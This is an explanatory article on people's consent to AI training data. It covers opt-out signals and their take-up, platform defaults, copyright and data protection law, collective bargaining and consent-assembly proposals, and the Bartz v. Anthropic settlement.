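| 10 | 88.9% |
| 100 | 72.8% |
| 200 | 26.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

One person can lower the chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point. This protects her, because nobody can learn much from the model about whether she took part, but it also means her refusal has almost no influence on the model. A large group might lower the chance much more, but the table shows only the largest drop the guarantee permits. If the remaining data is enough to teach the ability, the chance could stay at 90% even after all 500 people have left.

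Groups that change their data together face the same limit. *Crowding Out The Noise* repeated the experiment with freelancers who put a marker in their CVs, and similar experiments on images and bank records, at values of $\varepsilon$ from 15 down to 1. The stricter the privacy, the larger the group had to be to succeed, because the training program limited each member's influence and added noise that obscured what remained. A company could use stricter privacy as an excuse to weaken organised users, though the paper found no specific evidence that any has. Stricter privacy also made the company's own models less accurate. Members of a group may want some privacy too, since a company that can identify them could retaliate.

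Real language models offer much weaker guarantees than those assumed in the table. The one-billion-parameter VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it appeared in September 2025, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. The noise added for differential privacy made training less stable and required much larger batches and more computation. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* rates its performance as roughly equal to that of ordinary language models from about five years earlier.

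Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* description gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence (a stretch of training text), not for each person. By the same calculation as in the table, removing one sequence could in principle lower the chance that the model has an ability from 90% to 26%. For a person whose writing fills ten sequences, or a private detail that appears in ten different places, $\varepsilon$ becomes 20, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

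A guarantee for each record also treats large and small owners differently. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 per article, a blogger with one article has almost no influence on the model, but a newspaper that withdraws 500 articles at once is in the bottom row of the table. The developer could instead limit each owner's total influence, but would then have to add far more noise or use much less of the newspaper's data.

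## Opt-outs in use and what people say they want

Most people and organisations that can opt out of AI training have not done so. Websites provide the best records, because anyone can read a site's robots.txt file. *Who sets the consent signal?* covers every reachable site on lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026. Of these 3,445,751 sites, 45,837 (1.3%) had some form of opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% for German domains to 3.82% for Czech ones.

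The true opt-out rates are probably somewhat higher, because the lists came from Common Crawl and rarely include sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list.

In every country, two kinds of signal together made up more than 93% of the opt-outs. The first, a crawler rule, tells a crawler named in robots.txt, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away. The second, a Content Signal, is a line in the same file that states what a company may do with a page after fetching it. Allen introduced Content Signals for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, in *Giving users choice with Cloudflare's new Content Signals Policy*. Content Signals accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones.

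Crawler rules often leave some crawlers unblocked. Depending on the country, between 20% and 42% of the sites that used these rules named only one company's crawlers. Only 18% of sites with crawler rules in Hungary and 53% in Poland blocked Common Crawl, so developers could still get many of the remaining sites' pages from its archive.

### When a platform decides for its customers

Content Signals are common on Czech and Slovak sites because of one company, Shoptet, which runs a platform for online shops. Its default settings allow search engines to use a shop's pages, disallow AI training and set no preference about AI answers. Archived copies of 25 shops show that these settings appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, probably in a single update. Without the Shoptet shops' signals, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

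Take-up depends heavily on whether the owner has to do anything, as these figures from *Who sets the consent signal?* show.

| Sites | What the owner has to do to opt out | Share that opt out this way |
|---|---|---|
| Polish shops on the IdoSell platform | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Czech shops on Shoptet | Nothing | 60.3% |
| Sites served through Cloudflare | Switch on its ready-made robots.txt | 0.32% to 2.09% |
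| Squarespace sites | Switch on a setting | 0.19% |

Polish shopkeepers are very unlikely to object to AI training five hundred times as often as people with Squarespace sites, and many owners have presumably never looked at the setting. But the platforms have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole difference. About 1% of Shoptet's shops have a line that allows all uses, and most of the other shops without the opt-out have no Content Signal.

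The study calls this "delegated consent", because the platform sends a signal on the owner's behalf. The signal may still match what the owner wants, and it protects people who would never have got round to opting out. Delegated consent also lets one company remove thousands of sites from training data or put them back. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, files that seemed to belong to a single site were the most common source of opt-outs, but software had apparently generated many of these too.

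A vote on training data would have a similar problem if a platform could cast thousands of ballots for customers without their knowledge. Counting opt-outs as refusals therefore overstates how many owners have decided, and counting the remaining sites as willing overstates it much more.

### Who opts out

Large sites opt out far more often than small ones. The best-known earlier study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), examined the websites in three collections of AI training data. *Who sets the consent signal?* reports that 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The two studies covered different kinds of sites, so the 2026 figure of 1.3% doesn't mean that refusals have fallen since.

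The 2026 study also found that sites on a list of the world's most popular were more likely to opt out, at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of other sites in the same country. Among 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. News organisations also opt out more than most. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, published by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites IPTC monitors block Common Crawl's crawler.

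Refusals therefore remove a good deal of professionally produced text, including reputable news, and leave most small sites in. The language of a site matters too, since a change in Shoptet's default can affect how much Czech and Slovak text is available for training. (In experiments with small models, respecting robots.txt had little effect on general knowledge but a clearer one on medicine.)

The difference has at least three possible explanations, and the data can't separate them. One is resources, since a newspaper can pay someone to maintain its robots.txt file and a hobbyist probably can't. Popular sites may also have more valuable text to protect, and small sites may want AI search tools to find them.

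### One training signal for four companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a shared opt-out signal. Site owners would no longer need to keep up with the names of each company's crawlers. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives an example from the proposal:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
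Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use, AI training, where it would normally name a crawler. The second line disallows that use for the whole site, and the third allows it for the press kit. The main advantage of this format over adding a new kind of instruction is that crawlers can already read it.

Existing rules don't automatically count as the new signal. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that even a general rule disallowing all crawlers doesn't count as a training preference. Each site needs new lines, which platforms such as Shoptet could presumably add for all their customers at once.

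Microsoft plans to honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027. Anthropic has begun building support for it but has given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months", describes the effort as voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It makes no promise about pages OpenAI has already collected.

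Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is a draft, not an IETF standard. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit such a draft and that more than 1,000 arrive each year. The IETF's working group on AI preferences had already adopted two other drafts, one defining the uses a site can allow or refuse and the other explaining how to write these preferences in robots.txt. The group may adopt Kelley's draft, merge it with the robots.txt draft, or do neither. Cooper thinks it could become the usual method anyway if enough sites use it.

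The signal covers only training, so a chatbot answering a question may still fetch a page from a site that refused training. Companies call this grounding, and the working group is still arguing about how to define it and similar ways of using pages to answer questions. The signal's omission of search is harder to explain, because the group has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. Cooper notes that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have made it simple for sites to allow search and refuse training.

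For now, companies will interpret the same lines differently. Google will also use them to keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, according to Rijo. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes Microsoft's separate settings for training and grounding, which let a newspaper refuse training and still allow Copilot to cite its articles. Neither company will lower a site's ordinary search ranking for using the signal.

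In 2026, Google also began testing a control that lets sites opt out of AI answers in its search engine. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from those features. Google's help page adds that similar content from other sites may still appear there. Copies can therefore weaken an opt-out from AI answers, just as they weaken an opt-out from training, and the site that opted out also loses its link.

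Some publishers' representatives have criticized the signal. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing", because the companies backing it have not promised to stop buying pages from other firms' crawlers or using Common Crawl. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that training remains allowed unless a site refuses. Meta has not committed to the signal.

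Abu-Fadel also cites figures from ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publishers' properties for 30 days. Only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler doesn't have to reread the file before fetching each page. The figures show that the crawlers often looked at the rules, but not whether they obeyed them.

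### People without a website

The new signal does not help the woman who posted a boiler guide on someone else's forum. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 workshop paper that robots.txt is an incomplete solution for creators who do not control the sites where their work appears.

People without a website mostly depend on forms and account settings, such as the chatbot setting that stops training on future conversations. Companies may also offer other protections. Microsoft, for example, promises in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses before training. This may help someone worried about exposure, but someone who doesn't want to help train the model at all still has to find the setting.

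Users may also have to respond to new terms. In October 2026, Meta changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from websites connected to them to develop and train its products. After complaints from artists and small businesses, it moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train", and limited the permission to advertising and business products. Cole (2026) argues in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the revised terms still give Meta plenty of room to use people's data for product development.

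Users in the EU and the UK can object through a form in Meta's privacy settings. The form has separate options for Meta's AI and for information from third parties, and asks people to explain their objection. Two Instagram users told their followers that Meta had approved their objections. When Cole tried the form from an American account, with her connection routed through London and then Belgium, she got an error message that the form was available only in certain regions. So a person's control over the same kind of post can depend on where she opened her account.

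### The law behind the signals

Meta's form reflects the right to object under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart. When someone objects, a company relying on "legitimate interest" must stop using her personal data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. This right covers information about people, so it would do little for someone who wrote a boiler guide that says nothing about her.

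Copyright law gives her a different way to refuse. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, including for commercial AI, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online works, "machine-readable means" are one appropriate way to reserve it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to following machine-readable preferences, and Cooper says the signatories include most of the largest American and European developers.

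Courts have yet to settle which signals count. *Who sets the consent signal?* describes several cases:

- A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.
- A court in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.
- A Hamburg appeal court called it disputed whether a statement in ordinary language is enough, and Germany's highest civil court had not ruled on the appeal by October 2026.

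National laws also differ. Germany requires a machine-readable reservation, Poland also asks for metadata and Slovakia's text sets no particular form.

The law assumes that the rights holder made the reservation, but this is often doubtful. A platform's default produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs in the five countries, and it is unclear whether a court would treat these as the owner's decision. The Hamburg court did treat an image agency's reservation as the photographer's, but the two had a contract. Conversely, the boiler guide's author may own the copyright but can't put a reservation in the forum's file.

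Most of these rules work better for future models than for existing ones. Microsoft will apply the new signal as it crawls, so it presumably won't act on a site's refusal until its crawler next visits. Newton-Rex (2024) argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that no company introducing an opt-out had been required to retrain its models without the refused works. His example is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was still in use in November 2024. If an author had opted out a month after training ended, the opt-out would still have had no effect on that model more than two years later.

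When developers train a new model, they can exclude text collected before a site opted out, as Apertus's developers did. But companies that apply opt-outs only to new crawls can keep using that older text.

### What creators say and what they do

Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for creators' rights, contrasts the low take-up of opt-outs with what creators say they want. He cites a 2024 poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said AI developers must ask copyright holders' permission before using their works and 93% called for payment. Polls of authors and visual artists gave roughly similar results. But when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with the AI company Stability AI, only 10% did.

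These figures can both be accurate, because the poll asked whether developers should need permission, not whether the musicians would give it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 musicians want to be asked, and that 850 of these would accept a particular deal. If the other 100 opt out, then 10% of the musicians have opted out and everybody gets what they want, except being asked first. It is equally possible that all 950 would have refused and 850 never heard about the opt-out. We can't tell from the two percentages which is closer to the truth, and they come from different groups of people. Musicians with strong views may also have been more likely to answer the poll.

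Cloudflare's figures have a similar limitation. Among customers who took action on AI crawlers, 85.2% blocked them and 10% allowed them. But most customers take no action, and those who look for the setting are probably the ones who want to block something.

Newton-Rex thinks most people miss their chance to opt out because they don't realise they have one. At Udemy, a platform for online courses, many teachers learned about an opt-out period only after it had ended. This seems a good explanation for individuals, but less so for large publishers. More than 40% of the 100 biggest English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers in February 2024, 15 months after the release of ChatGPT, and their managers almost certainly knew about AI by then. Some may have been hoping for a licensing deal.

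**Effort.** Even someone who knows about opt-outs may not have time to use them all. Newton-Rex has published music on at least eight platforms, as well as sheet music and articles elsewhere, and would have to opt out separately in each place that allows it. The IPTC recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to news publishers. The shared signal should help show how much effort matters, at least for site owners. If refusals rise sharply in 2027 without a change in platform defaults, many owners probably wanted to refuse earlier but found it too much trouble.

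A contributor may reasonably decide that opting out is pointless if other sites have copies of her work or if crawlers ignore her instructions. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that crawlers obey robots.txt less as its rules become stricter, that many rarely check it, and that some pretend to be crawlers with fewer restrictions. It also cites research in which many content owners did not trust developers to respect their preferences. In the economic models, even a refusal that the developer respects changes little if other people's data teaches the model the same things.

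Some people don't opt out because they are happy for developers to use their work. Others object mildly, but not enough to risk losing visitors. In 2024, Newton-Rex warned that people who refused to let their work be used for training could disappear from search engines. The newer controls partly address this concern because they don't affect ordinary search rankings. But Microsoft still warns publishers that refusing to let their content be used for grounding could make them less visible in its AI products.

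The sharp difference between platforms with and without a default opt-out suggests that lack of awareness and effort account for much of the low take-up among small sites. It doesn't show what those owners would choose if someone explained the options and asked them. *Who sets the consent signal?* suggests surveying owners on hosted platforms about whether they know the setting exists. Services could also require an answer when people sign up. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and their answers are much better evidence of a decision than a default in either direction. Requiring an answer would still miss people whose work appears on other people's sites.

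### Permission that depends on the use

A yes-or-no question about training also fails to capture that many people object only to certain uses. A singer may be glad to have her songs in a music teaching tool but not in one that imitates her voice for advertisements. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony's AI research division argue that consent to training can't capture this difference. Once a developer has trained a model, the singer has no direct control over how people use it, for how long, or what happens to the results.

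They propose adding a second point of consent when somebody uses the model. By default, the model could not draw on a rights holder's work, but rights holders would set conditions under which it could. A software agent would check each user's request against those conditions before the model produced anything. A teacher asking for a practice piece in the singer's style might get one, while an advertising agency would not. The singer could also limit where people share the results.

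This would cover some things that copyright often doesn't. Imitating an artist's style is not usually an infringement, although it is one of the main things that artists worry about. It could also make people more willing to contribute, because agreeing to one use would no longer mean agreeing to all of them. (Sony has a commercial interest here, as it owns a large music business.)

Songs with many owners would be harder to handle. A track may involve singers, a songwriter, a producer and the owner of a sampled recording. If five people each allow 80% of possible uses, and their choices are independent, all five agree on only about 33% of uses. The group would need a rule for whether one person can veto a use the other four want. Hutiri and colleagues also point out that some folk songs belong to a community and have no individual owner to set the conditions.

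The extra choices may put people off too. The TDM Reservation Protocol, a format for text and data mining, lets site owners attach their own conditions. In each of the five countries, it was the main mechanism in at most 1.73% of opt-outs. If few people switch on a simple setting, even fewer will probably write detailed rules, so whoever supplies the standard conditions would make many of the decisions.

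A check at the time of use works best when a request names an artist or clearly describes her style, but many requests do neither. If someone asks for a sad song about a lighthouse, the model may use patterns from thousands of musicians, and the agent would have no obvious way to tell whose conditions apply. The developer would also have to run the check honestly, and people who had downloaded the model could leave it out. A novelist who objects to machines writing fiction would gain little, because the check limits requests connected with her own books and the model could still write other novels.

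## Proposals and working examples of collective data governance

People who have no time to opt out on every platform could let a data intermediary decide for them. This is a trust, cooperative, union or similar body that makes decisions or bargains about data on behalf of its members. It can study contracts that few members would read, and it can threaten to withhold far more data than any one member could.

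Four recent proposals would create bodies for collective data governance, or something close to them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain with AI companies in groups. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, would also require the companies to bargain. The other two rely on panels chosen by lot. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes panels that make recommendations, while *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, by the economist Maximilian Kasy, proposes panels whose decisions are binding.

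| Proposal | Who belongs | How the group decides | Whether one person can still refuse | What makes the developer comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | People who join a group in their field or community | Each group chooses | Each group chooses | Its need for the group's data |
| Data rights associations | Members of a certified association | Mostly by democratic vote | She can leave, after a notice period | A legal duty to bargain, with arbitration |
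| Consent assemblies | Everyone the data use affects | A panel discusses it and needs 75% agreement | Yes, by opting out | Regulators, if they adopt the recommendation |
| Kasy's councils | Everyone the data is about | A panel decides | The proposal includes no way out | The decision is binding |

### Bargaining as a group

The case for bargaining starts with how little it costs to copy information. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more copy, so it pushes the price of a text or dataset close to zero. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies have helped keep information worth producing. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI weakens some of these protections, because a model can extract what is useful in a work without copying the parts the law protects. Most of the value then goes to whoever has the money to exploit the information, and everyone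 else has less reason to produce it.

In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few owners, or even one, would hold most financial and informational power. This scenario is speculative, but the claim about prices is better supported because it agrees with economic models in which payments to individuals fall towards zero.

An intermediary could hold its members' data and release it to a company on conditions. The company might have to pay, report how it used the data, or accept limits on what it builds.

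In the boiler example, the model loses 9 points only if A and B both withdraw their copies of the manual. Suppose each point is worth $1,000 to the developer. Neither can charge anything alone, but together they could ask for up to $9,000. The developer could then offer B $5,000 to sell separately, which is more than B's half of the $9,000. B accepts, and A gets nothing because the developer no longer needs her copy. If A expects this, she will try to sell first for less, and the price falls towards zero again.

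Someone outside the group can accidentally do the same damage by posting the manual for free. Vincent and colleagues advise producers to publish, as far as possible, in ways that stop AI companies from taking data without negotiating. This could mean more paywalls and logins, which would keep out human readers too. The main objection to voluntary bargaining is therefore that it works only for data a company needs and can't get elsewhere.

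Vincent and colleagues see competition law as perhaps the most basic obstacle. Producers may be afraid to organise because sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. They ask regulators to state that such groups are legal, but acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could also create "labor cartel" conditions. For example, a group that held nearly all the data on a rare disease could overcharge a university hospital as easily as a large AI company.

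### A legal duty to bargain

Data rights associations would get their bargaining power from a law. (The two bargaining proposals share an author, Matt Prewitt of the RadicalxChange Foundation.) Cochrane and colleagues describe a procedure modelled on American labour law:

1. An association shows a regulator that a company's product affects its members. One way to qualify is to have 25,000 members who use the product, and another is to have members whose data earns the company an estimated $1 million a year.
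2. The regulator certifies the association. The company must then negotiate in good faith and hand over relevant information.
3. If the talks fail, each side submits a final offer and a neutral panel picks one of the two. The panel can't split the difference, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.
4. The resulting terms bind the company. The association can check compliance through independent audits and go to court over a breach.

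The strength of this plan is that its threshold depends on the number of people, not on how much their data adds to a model. An association of 25,000 chatbot users could demand talks even if the model would be just as good without their conversations. The company would also need the association's permission to use members' data in AI models, and it could not pay people to stay out of the association. In the boiler example, this would greatly limit the developer's ability to buy B off.

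The plan also deals with data that reveals something about other people. If one association's agreements unreasonably harm the data rights of another association's members, the second association could sue the first. For example, if a woman refused to share her genome but her brother shared his through a different association, her association might be able to sue over the terms on which his is shared.

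Cochrane and colleagues point to two American precedents. A 1922 law let farmers bargain with grain buyers through cooperatives, and musicians used collective organisations to enforce performance rights that most of them could not defend alone. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that has trained on a manual doesn't need it again, while a grain buyer needs a new harvest every year. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much a song contributed to a model's output, whereas the number of times it is played can be counted.

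The main objection is how much new law and administration this requires. Congress or a state would have to pass the law, and a regulator would have to certify the associations, oversee them and sometimes organise them into joint negotiations. To be certified, an association must serve the public interest, judged by factors like those for American broadcast licences. A government could use this condition to favour associations it agrees with. The threshold is also a problem for small groups. A thousand patients with a rare disease would need to join a coalition or prove serious harm to a community that represents many others.

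### Panels that give or refuse consent

Bargaining groups don't represent people who never join or people who appear in other people's data. A photograph of a birthday party may show guests who have no account on the site where someone posted it. For old photographs, a company may have no practical way to find everyone and ask for consent. Kyi and colleagues argue that a panel could decide in such cases, and that its members would have time to understand the question, which hardly anyone understands when clicking through a consent notice.

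Consent assemblies are modelled on citizens' assemblies, which governments have used for subjects such as abortion and climate policy. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 from those who volunteer, so that the panel resembles the population. In a consent assembly, members would hear from the company requesting data and from independent experts, then discuss the request. They could accept it, refuse it or set conditions. Each decision would cover one purpose, such as improving websites, so that the public wouldn't need a separate assembly for every company.

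Kyi and colleagues wrote two fictional accounts of an assembly, rather than holding one, and asked one outside expert whether the accounts were realistic. In the first, the assembly lets websites use data to improve their design but not to run advertising experiments. In the second, it refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded before they knew about such systems. These decisions are invented, so they aren't evidence of what real people would choose.

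Kyi and colleagues cite a study of real assemblies on other subjects, in which 75% of the proposed policies had more than 90% agreement. This is encouraging, but those members drafted their recommendations together and could leave out whatever divided them. Assembly members may find it harder to compromise on whether a company can train on people's family photographs.

Under the proposal, only recommendations with at least 75% agreement are passed on. If 70 of 100 members want to refuse a use of data, the assembly makes no recommendation and the existing rule stays in force. So 26 members are enough to keep a use going if companies may use data by default, or to block it if companies need consent first. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the default, which someone other than the assembly chooses.

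The most serious objection is that the assembly decides for people who disagree with it. Kyi and colleagues accept that individuals lose some autonomy and suggest letting people opt out of the collective decision. This protects determined objectors, but they again have to find the opt-out form themselves. Enforcement is also uncertain. In the basic version of the proposal, a company can decline a recommendation if it explains why, although regulators could turn recommendations into codes of conduct under European data protection law.

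### Letting the people in the data set the goal

Kasy agrees that a panel should decide, but he wants its decisions to bind whoever runs the system. He starts from a weakness of differential privacy, a technique that limits each person's influence on a model.

He gives the example of employers who want to avoid hiring people who will have children or relatives to care for. Let $Y_i$ be whether applicant $i$ will have such responsibilities, and let $X_i$ be publicly available facts about her. If a differentially private system asks applicants about their plans, answering carries almost no risk for any one of them, so they all answer. The system can then learn the coefficients $\beta$ in

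$$\hat Y_i = X_i \cdot \beta$$

and use them to predict the responsibilities of any applicant from public facts, including someone who never answered. Everyone's answer was safe for the person who gave it, but together the answers let employers turn away future parents. Kasy compares differential privacy in such cases to a subsidy for carbon emissions, because it encourages each person to do something that harms the whole group.

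He proposes that a small panel, drawn by lot from the people the data is about, decide what data an organisation collects and what goal its algorithms are designed to meet. Panel members would be paid and have access to experts. A school district, a police department and a gig platform's workers could each have their own panel. The best argument for this is that the panel directly controls how data is used. It could forbid employers to screen out carers, whatever the source of the data, whereas applicants who only withhold their own answers can be undercut by others who give theirs.

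Kasy calls democratic control of this kind the only way to make sure AI serves everybody. This seems too strong, because a law against using such predictions in hiring would protect the applicants too. Binding panels would also need legal backing, and the essay doesn't explain how they would get it.

A harder objection is that people's interests can differ. Job applicants mostly share an interest in not being screened out, but the people whose writing goes into a general language model want incompatible things. The model also has thousands of uses, so a panel would have to rule on each one or delegate most of the decisions. And if a panel voted to share hospital records, a patient who disagreed would have no way to keep hers out.

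### The Bartz settlement

The best-documented working case came out of a class action against Anthropic. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company because it had downloaded books from two pirate libraries. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds everyone who does not opt out in time. On 20 July 2026 a judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. The figures below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

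The class in the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement consists of the copyright owners of 482,460 listed books. A book was listed only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. An author who had never registered her book was outside the class even if Anthropic had downloaded it. The judge refused to hear objections from people outside the class, but they can still bring their own cases. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) describes their objections as the most substantial and reports that some separate lawsuits have already begun.

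**Decisions.** Court-appointed lawyers negotiated for the class, with the three authors as its representatives. The judge decided whether the result was fair, without a vote by the members. She received 54 objections or comments and overruled every objection.

Class members had until 9 February 2026 to opt out and keep their right to sue. The administrator received 350 valid requests on time, covering 1,802 books, or about 0.4% of the list. The judge also accepted two late requests, one from an author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and had not understood the English notice, and one from her nephew, who was also her co-author. She rejected a request that an entertainment lawyer sent in June, because the administrator had already sent him three notices.

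American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the whole list. Even the usual minimum of $750 per work would have cost Anthropic about $360 million. The owners' power therefore came from the threat of damages, not from how much their books improved a model.

By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the books. That is much higher than the small share of websites that opt out of training, probably because of the money on offer and the administrator's effort to reach owners, which included sending notices to nearly 595,000 possible members. But a publisher can claim many books, so the figure doesn't show that 91.3% of authors took part.

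The settlement did much less to control AI. Some objectors wanted the court to order the deletion of models, a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Anthropic's outputs or an end to training on scanned books. The judge held that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it says it trained none of its commercially released language models on them. The owners received compensation for the copying, but the settlement did not change the models. Members can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

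In November 2026, the settlement money had not yet been paid out. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award. The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Two law firms that the judge left out of the fee award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

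### Votes at Facebook and a union at *Le Monde*

In 2009, after a controversy about its handling of users' data, Facebook began to let users comment and vote on changes to its data policies. Few took part, and the company ended the scheme in 2012. Users could vote against a policy but could not propose their own, and only the company's own promise committed it to holding the votes.

Cochrane and colleagues blame the low turnout on the design. Users knew far less than the company about what the policies meant, and hardly anyone in 2011 could have foreseen that their posts would help train generative AI. This is a good argument for giving a smaller group time to study the question. But many users may not have cared enough to vote, and we can't tell from the Facebook record which explanation is right.

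*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* won 25% of the revenue from the paper's AI deals through their existing union. The newspaper can't easily replace its journalists, so they had leverage over their employer and didn't need to threaten the AI company. Forum users and freelance writers have no such employer to bargain with.

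### Holding a group together

The easier it is for members to leave a group, the less the group can promise a developer. Cochrane and colleagues would allow associations to require advance notice and to limit departures to certain periods. These rules help keep the group together, but they delay members who want to leave because they object to a deal.

Leaving an association also doesn't guarantee that a member's data stays out of training. If the association agrees that a company may train on its members' conversations, a member who objects can leave. But she then falls under the company's own terms or the general terms that some association has negotiated, and these may allow training too, so she would still need an ordinary opt-out.

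Outsiders can weaken a group's bargaining position more than its own members do. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free public collections such as Common Crawl as substitutes that hold down the price of commercial data. A union of people who write boiler guides, for example, would have to compete with every boiler guide already in Common Crawl.

Cochrane and colleagues propose a partial solution to companies getting round an association's terms by turning to non-members. If an association wins a protection that could sensibly apply to everyone, such as a ban on selling certain information to data brokers, the company would have to give it to all similar users by default. But this also gives people less reason to join, since they would get the protection without paying a membership fee. Payments can go to members alone, so an association that needs members has an incentive to bargain for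 money before limits on data use.

To raise membership, the plan would let companies show users a randomly ordered list of associations, and even require users to join one. Associations would gain many members this way, but many of those members might know little about the association they had joined, and its leaders would then be speaking for people who had never told them what they wanted.

Leaders can also have interests of their own. In the Bartz case, the lawyers first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund. The judge instead based the fee on hours worked and awarded about $101.5 million. Lawyers who expect a percentage have good reason to prefer a large payment to a restriction on the company's models, because a restriction doesn't produce money for their fee.

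Authors and publishers also disagree about how to divide the money. In October 2026 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the judge that the process for settling these disputes was confusing, buggy and tilted towards publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026). This is an allegation from an organisation that is not a party to the case, and the judge had earlier rejected a similar worry about the official who rules on disputes. Textbook authors have a particular reason for concern, because the split for educational works depends on the publishing contract, while owners of other books can choose a standard split.

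The proposals offer minorities some protection, but it doesn't always reach the people who need it. When many associations negotiate together, Cochrane and colleagues would let two thirds of the associations in any one size class (small, medium or large) block an offer. This protects small associations as a class, but not people who share an unpopular view and are scattered across associations of every size. An assembly of 100 has a similar problem, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would have one seat on average. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with different concerns. A separate assembly could keep its group's data out of a model, but the group would still be affected by a model trained on everyone else's data.

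### A say in the use or a share of the money

Most existing data deals give the people who produced the data neither control nor money. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. In the other 17, a publisher or platform kept the proceeds. Google, for example, pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. One of the exceptions is a deal with the publisher HarperCollins that pays $5,000 per book and gives half to the author.

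A share of the revenue doesn't by itself let anyone decide what a model may do. A journalist at *Le Monde* may receive part of the 25%, but a chatbot can still summarise her articles for people who would otherwise have read them. The Bartz settlement pays a novelist about $3,000 to divide with her publisher, whether or not she objects to AI models that write novels. Royalties based on Shapley values would have the same limit.

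Payment can make it harder to refuse the use of data later. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, includes credits for using OpenAI's products. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the more a publisher builds on such products, the harder it is to switch. Members of a collective who depend on the income may also vote against restrictions that would reduce it.

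An association could set terms on how its members' data is used. Cochrane and colleagues imagine one whose members don't want their chatbot conversations used to train AI companions, systems that simulate intimate relationships. The AI company would train its models in a computing environment that produces cryptographic proof of which data went into which model, and the association would audit the results without seeing anyone's conversations.

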